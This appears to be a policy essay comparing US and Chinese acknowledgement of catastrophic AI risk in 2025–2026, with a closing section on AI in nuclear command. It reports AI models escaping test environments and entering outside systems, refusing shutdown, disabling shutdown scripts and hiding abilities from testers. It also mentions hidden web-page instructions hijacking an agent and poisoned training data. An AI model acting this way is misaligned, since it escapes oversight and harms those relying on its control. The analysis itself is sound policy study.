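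Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he did so after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump himself explained that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its first sentence credits American leadership partly to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

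Under the order, security agencies, including the National Security Agency, run classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving access to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if big developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow, or if 30 days isn't long enough.

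Whether a model is "covered" depends on its ability to hack. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its operators or designing pathogens might never qualify, although Biden's order would have counted both abilities. The Congressional Research Service sees this as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Three days after his order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff. It also told them to make sure the systems they adopted were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", so the administration did want control over AI, at least when the government was using it.

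An official said in August that the testing framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published it by September. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a list of what counts as dangerous hacking could help hackers, but that reasoning doesn't obviously apply to the terms on which companies take part.

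The most burdensome American measure was outside this voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service briefly mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. This is the best American case for the third degree, but a doubtful one, because hacking ability can be a serious security problem without threatening mass death, and because Anthropic was already out of favour with Trump's supporters. A rule that applied to every developer would be better evidence.

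### From "hoax" to "bad elements"

In September, Trump was much more dismissive of the risk than his administration's documents were. On the 11th, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that he had no concerns about extinction, in a week when American lawmakers and staff at AI laboratories were calling for limits. In Ireland on the 13th, he conceded that there could be guardrails, but he later hardened his position. He said the only guardrails the country needed were a smart president and the United States itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

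Two weeks later he signed a document that is difficult to reconcile with this. On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

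1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

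Under the accord, companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Trump therefore endorsed the idea that American models might break into computers without being asked. This is the second degree of acknowledgement for a modest form of lost control, but the accord stops well short of acknowledging catastrophic risk. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus went further that same week, warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

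The accord is a weak commitment because it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Vance also said that day that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the controls into law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu read the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the series of safety failures.

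On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump told leaders that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that "we have to be very careful" in managing them. He immediately went on to oppose regulation that would "control and stifle" the technology and promised not to allow it.

Reporters heard one word of Trump's APEC remarks differently. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) ("Trump opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI at APEC summit in China"), from the Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi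 calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reports that he rejected global rules. If he said "robust", he was ruling out strong rules at home as well as abroad, but "globalist", which seems more likely given what most outlets reported, would leave room for American rules, including the kind that the accord mentions.

The speech only just counts as acknowledging a risk, though it goes further than the "hoax" remark did. "Bad elements" could mean fake videos or pandemics, and IANS found no new order, bill or rule connected to the speech.

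### What "super intelligence" acknowledges

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, which is what many of them fear most. A government that announced its arrival might therefore seem to be acknowledging a serious risk.

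Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" (SI) was not an acknowledgement of the risk. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order applies the new name to whatever American law already defines as AI. A spam filter therefore counts as SI. A week before the order, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social network, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

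The new name may make the risk harder to discuss. If every chatbot is called "super intelligence", officials need another term for a system that could outwit its operators, and people may take a warning about superintelligence to be about ordinary software. The name could also backfire on Trump, since it is more alarming than the old one and voters may take it literally. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have embraced it, despite what the White House said after the September summit. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting has Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi talking about keeping AI under human control.

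### Dissent in Congress and the administration

Members of Congress have been more willing than either administration to use the words "loss of control". In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that subverts oversight or efforts to shut it down. Developers would have to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without doing so. If the bill passed, it would put the United States firmly at the third degree. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still describing mandatory testing as something Congress might consider.

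Some Democrats have raised the subject in hearings about China, where the race argument is usually strongest. At a June 2025 hearing, Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AI that everyone would then have to deal with. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, has cited the danger of losing control of AI as one reason for a moratorium on new data centers.

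These members don't speak for their parties. Bills with more support from party leaders combine some testing or transparency with limits on state regulation. According to Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft that appeared the same week as the June order would set up a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. An earlier attempt to override the states failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Many of the senators who voted that way were thinking about children and musicians, not extinction, but they showed that Republicans would defy the industry on AI when they had a reason to.

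Disagreement within the administration is visible mostly in officials' failed proposals. The people who wanted an FDA-style regulator for AI got a voluntary 30-day review instead. Bessent's support for making AI companies legally liable is also hard to reconcile with Trump's reliance on self-policing.

### Explaining the swings

Trump may not believe in the risk, though that wouldn't explain why he planned to sign the broader testing order in May and then changed his mind. His September remarks fit this explanation. So does his government's tendency to act on hacking, which has already happened, while ignoring loss of control on a larger scale, which hasn't. A president's beliefs probably matter. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said Biden found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. But Trump has sounded worried before. In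 February 2024 he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", although he was talking mostly about fake videos.

Industry influence explains that episode better, if the reports of phone calls are right. But people in the industry wanted different things in 2026. Trump dismissed company leaders' calls for a slowdown in September. He also made Anthropic suspend access to a model. He seems to listen to particular people in the industry, Sacks above all, and mostly to those who tell him that rules are unnecessary.

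Dislike of regulation better explains the form of American policy. Nearly every measure from Vance's speech to the accord is voluntary, even where officials accepted that the danger was real. The Justice Department's fight against Colorado's discrimination law is further evidence, because that law has nothing to do with catastrophe. But the dislike is selective. The administration restricts chip exports and tells agencies which words to use, while avoiding standing rules that apply to all American developers.

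Party politics explains why Trump revoked Biden's order when he did. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, and Trump did so on his first day in office, before his officials could have reviewed what it had achieved. Party politics also explains the change of vocabulary from "safety" to "security". It explains much less of the substance of Trump's policy, since the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in his June 2026 order resemble those in the order he revoked.

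Rivalry with China can't by itself explain the swings in Washington's position, because American leaders feared China throughout. Biden's officials named loss of control in a legal text while tightening the chip controls, and Trump's officials first resisted testing and then introduced it. The June 2026 order came as Chinese models were catching up. On a simple version of the race argument, that should have made Washington less willing to test American models. The abilities of the new American models seem to have mattered more than China's progress.

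Rivalry more convincingly explains how little either administration was willing to sacrifice. Trump gave the American lead as his reason for abandoning the May signing, and neither president made all American developers slow down. Vance was unusually candid about this in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States might have to pause if AI were getting out of control. Vance had read a well-known forecast of such a disaster and didn't dismiss it. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

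## What do Chinese officials mean when they say AI needs brakes?

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab asked Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang about the technology at the forum in Davos (Cao, 2025, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*). Ding, who sits on the Communist Party's seven-member top committee, compared AI to a car on an expressway. In the official English wording, he said, "The driver would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal if he ..." (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation*).

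Ding wanted brakes so that China could develop AI quickly. He said China was developing AI mainly to modernise its economy and improve the lives of its 1.4 billion people. He promised that China would not "engage in excessive international competition", or "unrestrained" competition in the translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Either wording would still allow a good deal of competition. By his account China already had working brakes, since he said that its rules were robust and that it was confident of managing AI well.

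Ding warned that disorderly competition between countries would turn AI into a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people neglect, but he didn't describe a catastrophe. He pointed to the United Nations' experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity as a model for governing AI.

Jake Sullivan had made nearly the same argument for AI safety three months earlier. The argument is weaker for AI than for cars because carmakers know how to build brakes. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that leading AI scientists in both countries don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful (Sheehan, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). By Ding's own logic, AI development should slow down until someone works out how, but no Chinese leader has said so in public.

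### The official record up to July 2026

China's government formally acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Chinese scientists were already working on the problem. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*. Eleven research groups wrote a large part of them.

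It was less clear whether the scientists' worries had reached the leadership. Party leaders had said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged from the context that they meant national security and China's control over its own technology. Gao Wen, one of the scientists who worried early, had lectured the Politburo on AI and written about its catastrophic risks. He also said in December 2026 that "Development is paramount", so a Chinese expert can evidently worry about catastrophic risks and still put development first.

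In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held a plenum, one of the large meetings at which it sets policy for several years. The plenum's decision called for a system of oversight for AI safety. The instruction is only a few words long and appears in a passage on public safety, near the items on biosecurity and cybersecurity, but ministries have to act on such decisions.

At the Politburo's study session in April 2025, Xi warned that AI brought risks unlike any people had faced before and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That July, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and published an action plan for governing it. The plan, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), calls AI an "international public good". In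 its *World AI Conference Recap*, Concordia AI found detailed safety proposals in the plan but thought it unclear how anyone would carry them out.

At the conference on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. In January he had raised it at a Politburo session about future technologies in general.

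Safety was the second of Xi's four main points, after innovation and open source. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, saw even this as a change, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it only as a formality. Xi used an image similar to Ding's car, saying he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". He didn't explain how people might lose control of AI, or suggest that they might lose control of a Chinese model.

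### How the regulator's experts describe loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework gives the details. It is published every September by TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. The framework is voluntary, but each version has been more specific about loss of control than the last.

| Version | What TC260 wrote about loss of control |
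|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Nobody can rule out that a future AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first. Preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Some models have already refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers or broken into outside systems |

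The first two rows draw on The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Sheehan and Singer (2025) studied version 2.0 in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Its drafters recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and wanted humans to make the final decision at critical stages. They also warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to leave such material out of their training data. Sheehan and Singer say version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models. The drafters admitted that these models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but proposed little more than better assessment of security flaws.

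TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is already beginning to accelerate its own improvement, and urges "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of that improvement will outrun human foresight and control. It asks for research towards agreed norms on AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), a term that Chinese leaders avoid in speeches. The same paragraph calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority".

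TC260 published this on 14 September 2026, the same day that the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering". The two statements concern overlapping dangers, but Guo was replying to an American who wanted tighter restrictions on China, while TC260 was advising China's own regulators and companies.

The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further that November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expected and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considered this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

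### Where *anquan* leaves the meaning open

The official English text of Xi's July speech has "secure and controllable" in one place and "safe, secure and controllable" in another, so even the government's translators vary in how they translate *anquan*. The surrounding sentences don't always make the meaning clear. Right after saying that AI must stay under human control, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". He was complaining about American restrictions, and the Chinese term for "national security" also uses *anquan*.

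TC260's Framework 3.0 uses the single heading of "inherent" AI *anquan* risks for models that ignore instructions, attackers who trick models into producing illegal information, and foreign countries that use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips. An American engineer would recognise the first as a safety problem, but the second is partly about censorship, since Chinese law forbids a good deal of political speech, and the third is a trade dispute. An official who reported progress on AI *anquan* could mean any of them.

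"Controllable" (可控) is hardly clearer, since Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Specialists noticed the word Xi used for loss of control, 失控, because it is narrower and harder to dismiss. Even so, Arcesati doubted that Xi was worried about alignment as Western researchers understand it. The day before his speech, an essay in the party's top theory journal had described human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power.

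Chinese agencies also emphasise different dangers in the same product. In March 2026 several of them warned the public about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had become a craze. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and that the agent could misunderstand its user. The Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a joke on the agent's name, and warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

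Some Chinese experts have been more explicit. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that Framework 2.0 was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily reported. Hong Yanqing, a law professor, said in another commentary that the framework had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". The CAC didn't write either commentary, but it was willing to publish Wang's.

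### What companies have to do

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, Ng explains that China's policies range from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Catastrophic risk appears mostly at the voluntary end.

Sheehan calls China's binding AI rules the most detailed in the world. Developers must register and test models before offering them to the public. The early rules were meant to keep AI from disrupting the party's control of information. Regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and to restrict companion chatbots. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that minors may no longer have an AI partner.

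TC260's 2024 standard for this testing shows the order of priorities. It listed 31 risks that developers had to test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". TC260 also told developers to be careful with AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but those dangers weren't among the 31.

Beijing has been willing to make companies wait for the sake of content control. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, when Chinese companies were anxious to catch up with ChatGPT, but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after the regulator had approved it. The delay was a real sacrifice, and it would meet the test for the third degree of acknowledgement if its purpose had been to prevent catastrophe. Sheehan concludes that the rules haven't dramatically slowed Chinese innovation. That supports Ding's argument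 for brakes of this kind, but filtering a chatbot's answers is much easier than showing that an advanced model won't escape.

The standards may matter more in future. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC has not rushed to write new binding laws and instead keeps its influence through TC260. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The framework has five grades, the highest of which is "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance upgraded again"), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, even though it isn't compulsory.

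Rules for AI agents come closest to addressing the fear of losing control. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A TC260 report on agents concentrated on leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it also recommended limits on agents' autonomy. It proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

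Emergency planning has moved in the same direction. The national emergency plan of early 2025 lists AI among the dangers officials should monitor, and the government has since published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause created no new legal requirements.

### Who tests the models?

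In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the government testing bodies in Britain and America. It brought together existing universities and laboratories, and represents China in talks with foreign institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called it "potentially a kernel of important things to come", given how little China then had for dealing with catastrophic risk. At the 2025 conference in Shanghai it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

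Concordia AI regularly publishes independent tests of leading Chinese and foreign models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores the models' dangerous abilities and the strength of their safeguards, then combines the scores into a risk index. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, after a platform upgrade, it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These headlines, from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, describe the frontier as a whole and don't show that Chinese developers are worse than American ones. They do suggest that the brakes Ding described in 2025 have not kept up with AI's capabilities.

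Chinese developers themselves publish less about this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* named five companies that had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, all of them American, and criticized even these frameworks for having "weak teeth". DeepSeek did release safety results for its R1 model when *Nature* published the research in September 2025, but they mostly covered harmful answers and users talking a model out of its refusals.

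Chinese AI companies became more careful in the second half of 2026. According to Concordia AI's briefs, Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot curbed Kimi's use for hacking. They had reason for caution, because in August Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, much as American models had done elsewhere. Thorbecke (2026) argued in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Chinese and American companies and researchers need direct channels for sharing information about such incidents.

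ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers two publications from a major state-affiliated think tank. One found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against hackers. The other accepted that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. That ranking probably explains much of Chinese policy, since officials can believe a danger is real and still give it low priority.

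### What Beijing has not done

Beijing has set no limit on the computing power developers may use to train a model. It hasn't ordered a company to pause a training run, and it has no public rule requiring developers to show that a frontier model can't escape control or help make a pathogen before they release it. Xi warned about loss of control and encouraged open source in the same speech, although nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

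China's rules on generative AI also have a gap that matters for loss of control. They cover services that companies offer to the public in China, but exempt models that a company develops and uses internally. A laboratory could train a very capable model and use it for AI research without registering it. The exemption makes sense if the regulator is worried about what the public reads, but much less sense if the worry is an AI that improves itself, because that would probably happen inside a laboratory first.

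A general AI law might close the gap. Chinese scholars have written drafts, and Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. The United States has no such law either, and its federal tests are voluntary. But the CAC already has a registration system and trained staff, and companies are used to following its rules, so it could add a test for catastrophic risk more easily than Washington could.

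China has clearly reached the first degree of acknowledgement, and its leaders have been steadier about it than Trump. The frameworks reached the second degree when they warned about open-weight models, the kind Chinese companies mostly build. Chinese leaders haven't given this warning themselves. Some officials point to foreign models instead. The day before TC260 published Framework 3.0, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The House chairmen made a similar complaint about Chinese models. There is no clear case of China reaching the third degree.

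### Four readings of the record

Chinese officials may be sincerely worried. Sheehan and Singer give good reasons to believe that the frameworks reflect real thinking. TC260 released version 2.0 during a cybersecurity week for a Chinese audience, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. Alibaba and Huawei helped write it, and the first version had led to a plan for technical standards within four months. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would also have little reason to include advice on excluding missile data from training sets. However, officials have made companies spend money on content control but not on protection against catastrophe, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk, in both words and practice.

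A second reading is that "safety" mostly means the party's political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that key parts of the Chinese approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", since a model that reliably repeats the party line counts as safe. This reading explains the binding rules better than sincere worry about catastrophe does, but it doesn't explain why TC260 described models that disable their own shutdown scripts. The two motives also support each other, because a party that won't tolerate unsupervised newspapers has good reason to fear an AI that nobody can supervise. Sheehan and Singer include escape from the party's control among the fears behind the framework.

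Diplomatic ambition is clearest in Xi's speech. Along with his warnings, he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and celebrated the founding in Shanghai of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which grew out of the 2025 proposal. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum, called the organisation a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to draw poorer countries towards Chinese AI. Lu thinks Beijing talks more about safety now that its models are near the frontier, because a credible leader has to engage with other countries' concerns. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes a more modest aim, an equal say when countries set standards.

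Diplomacy probably explains the timing and setting of the speeches, but the frankest Chinese statements are the specific ones that TC260 and *Qiushi* published mainly for officials and companies at home. Xi's speech to an international audience in Shanghai was vague. If Beijing were only performing concern, one would expect it to be more specific with foreigners than at home.

The last interpretation, popular with American hawks, is that China talks about safety to slow the United States down. The events of September 2026 are strong evidence against it. A government with this aim could simply have welcomed the American calls for a slowdown, but Beijing attacked them. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) noted the apparent paradox of an American president siding with Beijing against restraint. Chinese experts outside government were less hostile to a slowdown. *What Does China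 Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) found scepticism among them rather than rejection, much as in the United States.

A more plausible version is that Beijing wants to offer safety measures in exchange for chips. This fits Xi's objection to stretching the concept of national security, which came straight after his call for human control, and TC260's decision to classify export controls as an AI risk. Sheehan takes the possibility seriously enough to advise American negotiators to walk away if the Chinese side wants only a bargain over chips. He adds that a half-hearted safety measure, adopted only as a concession, wouldn't work anyway.

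The record is consistent with Chinese officials being sincerely concerned about AI risk but ranking it well below growth and political order. Diplomacy affects how they present that concern. This judgement covers many people, who may not agree. A TC260 engineer may worry a great deal about self-improving models while a vice-premier thinks mainly about factories.

### Evidence that would separate them

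The CAC would reveal the most about officials' motives by extending registration to models that companies use only internally. Political censors would gain little from this, since the public never sees what these models write, and it would win China little support in Africa or Asia. The main reason to do it would be fear of what the models might do.

It would also help to know why Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. If the regulator asked for the delay because of the model's hacking or biological abilities, it may be an example of the third degree of acknowledgement, but if the company decided alone, the delay is evidence about Zhipu rather than the government. More information about incidents would help too. The Kimi K3 breach became known because British testers found it. A government that wanted its developers to learn from such failures would publish the ones its own testers found, even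 if doing so was somewhat embarrassing.

China's policy on open weights could help observers tell concern about catastrophe from commercial and diplomatic motives. In July, Arcesati couldn't tell whether talk of restricting foreign access to Chinese models came from worry about the models' behaviour or about technology leaks. In October, Concordia AI concluded that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end the release of open weights. A rule meant to prevent misuse would also have to cover domestic downloads, because a terrorist in China is as dangerous as one abroad.

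Chinese policy may also shift with the technical gap. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing shifts its emphasis between control and growth depending on how well it thinks China is doing. Lu similarly attributes the recent attention to safety to the success of Chinese models. Those models slipped down the rankings in late 2026. If the attention to loss of control depends on confidence, it should be weaker in the next framework, which TC260 will publish in September 2027 if it keeps to its schedule.

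## Why could Washington and Beijing agree on nuclear command?

Neither government has clearly made a sacrifice to reduce catastrophic AI risk, but they jointly accepted a limit on AI in November 2024. Meeting in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so during a dispute over chips, four months after China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States. The agreement is less surprising because it did not address much of nuclear command.

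### Where AI could enter

Nuclear command involves several jobs, and AI could take on part of each.

| Job | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Search radar and satellite data for missile launches | It reports an attack that isn't happening |
| Analysis | Combine warnings with intelligence about the enemy's forces | It mistakes an exercise for preparations for war |
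| Planning | Match weapons to targets and draft options for a leader | It leaves out the options that would calm a crisis |
| Launch | Pass on the order to fire, or give it | It fires when nobody has ordered it to |

Armed forces have automated parts of nuclear command for decades with software that follows fixed rules. Modern AI learns from examples instead, and there are hardly any examples of nuclear attacks. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS in Singapore, points out that an AI system might therefore do well in simulations and fail in a real crisis. It adds that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and that nobody may notice until a crisis.

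Outside experts disagree about how far nuclear forces have adopted AI. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring it into nuclear command. He directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which cares more about planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The one nuclear use they mention is protecting command networks from hackers. Yuan (2026) describes Chinese interest in AI that gives commanders information for their decisions and a better picture of a changing battlefield.

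Some of these uses could be helpful. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) mentions planning and predictive maintenance (working out which parts will fail before they do). Governments that want these benefits have a reason to oppose a general ban on AI in nuclear forces.

### How a war could start with a person in charge

Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise its targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it doesn't need their approval to fire. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains both terms. Neither covers what the person knows or how long they have to think.

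On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and that the satellite system was new and might be faulty. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the sensors. Having a person check the warning helped only because Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the computer and was willing to act on them.

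Even very accurate software would need officers like Petrov. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and the software never misses an attack but reports one by mistake on one day in 10,000. It would be right on 99.99% of days, but in a million days it would give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any alarm would be about 99% likely to be false. An officer who had seen the software be right for years might believe it anyway. This tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement is called automation bias, and Kimball warns that leaders under stress are vulnerable to it.

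Armed forces try to catch false alarms by comparing different kinds of sensor. Suppose radar is wrong as rarely as the satellite software, and independently of it. Both would be wrong on the same day only once in 100 million days, and an alarm from both would be about 99% likely to be real. But suppose engineers feed the radar and satellite data into a single AI model, which is wrong on one day in 10,000. The officer might still see two confirmations on the screen, but both would depend on the same model, and the alarm would again be about 99% likely to be false.

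Leaders also have very little time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine can take much less. By the time officers have checked a warning and reached the president, he may have only a few minutes to decide. Faster analysis could give him more time to think, but it could also make his advisers expect a faster answer, especially if they believe the enemy's software is just as quick. Kimball fears that commanders will choose from a menu of responses generated by an algorithm and overlook more creative solutions. Keeping the president in the loop would not prevent him from choosing one of those responses because of a false warning.

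Small failures can also add up. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that no current simulation can capture how all the parts of nuclear command would interact in a real crisis. Testing each part separately therefore can't show that the whole is safe.

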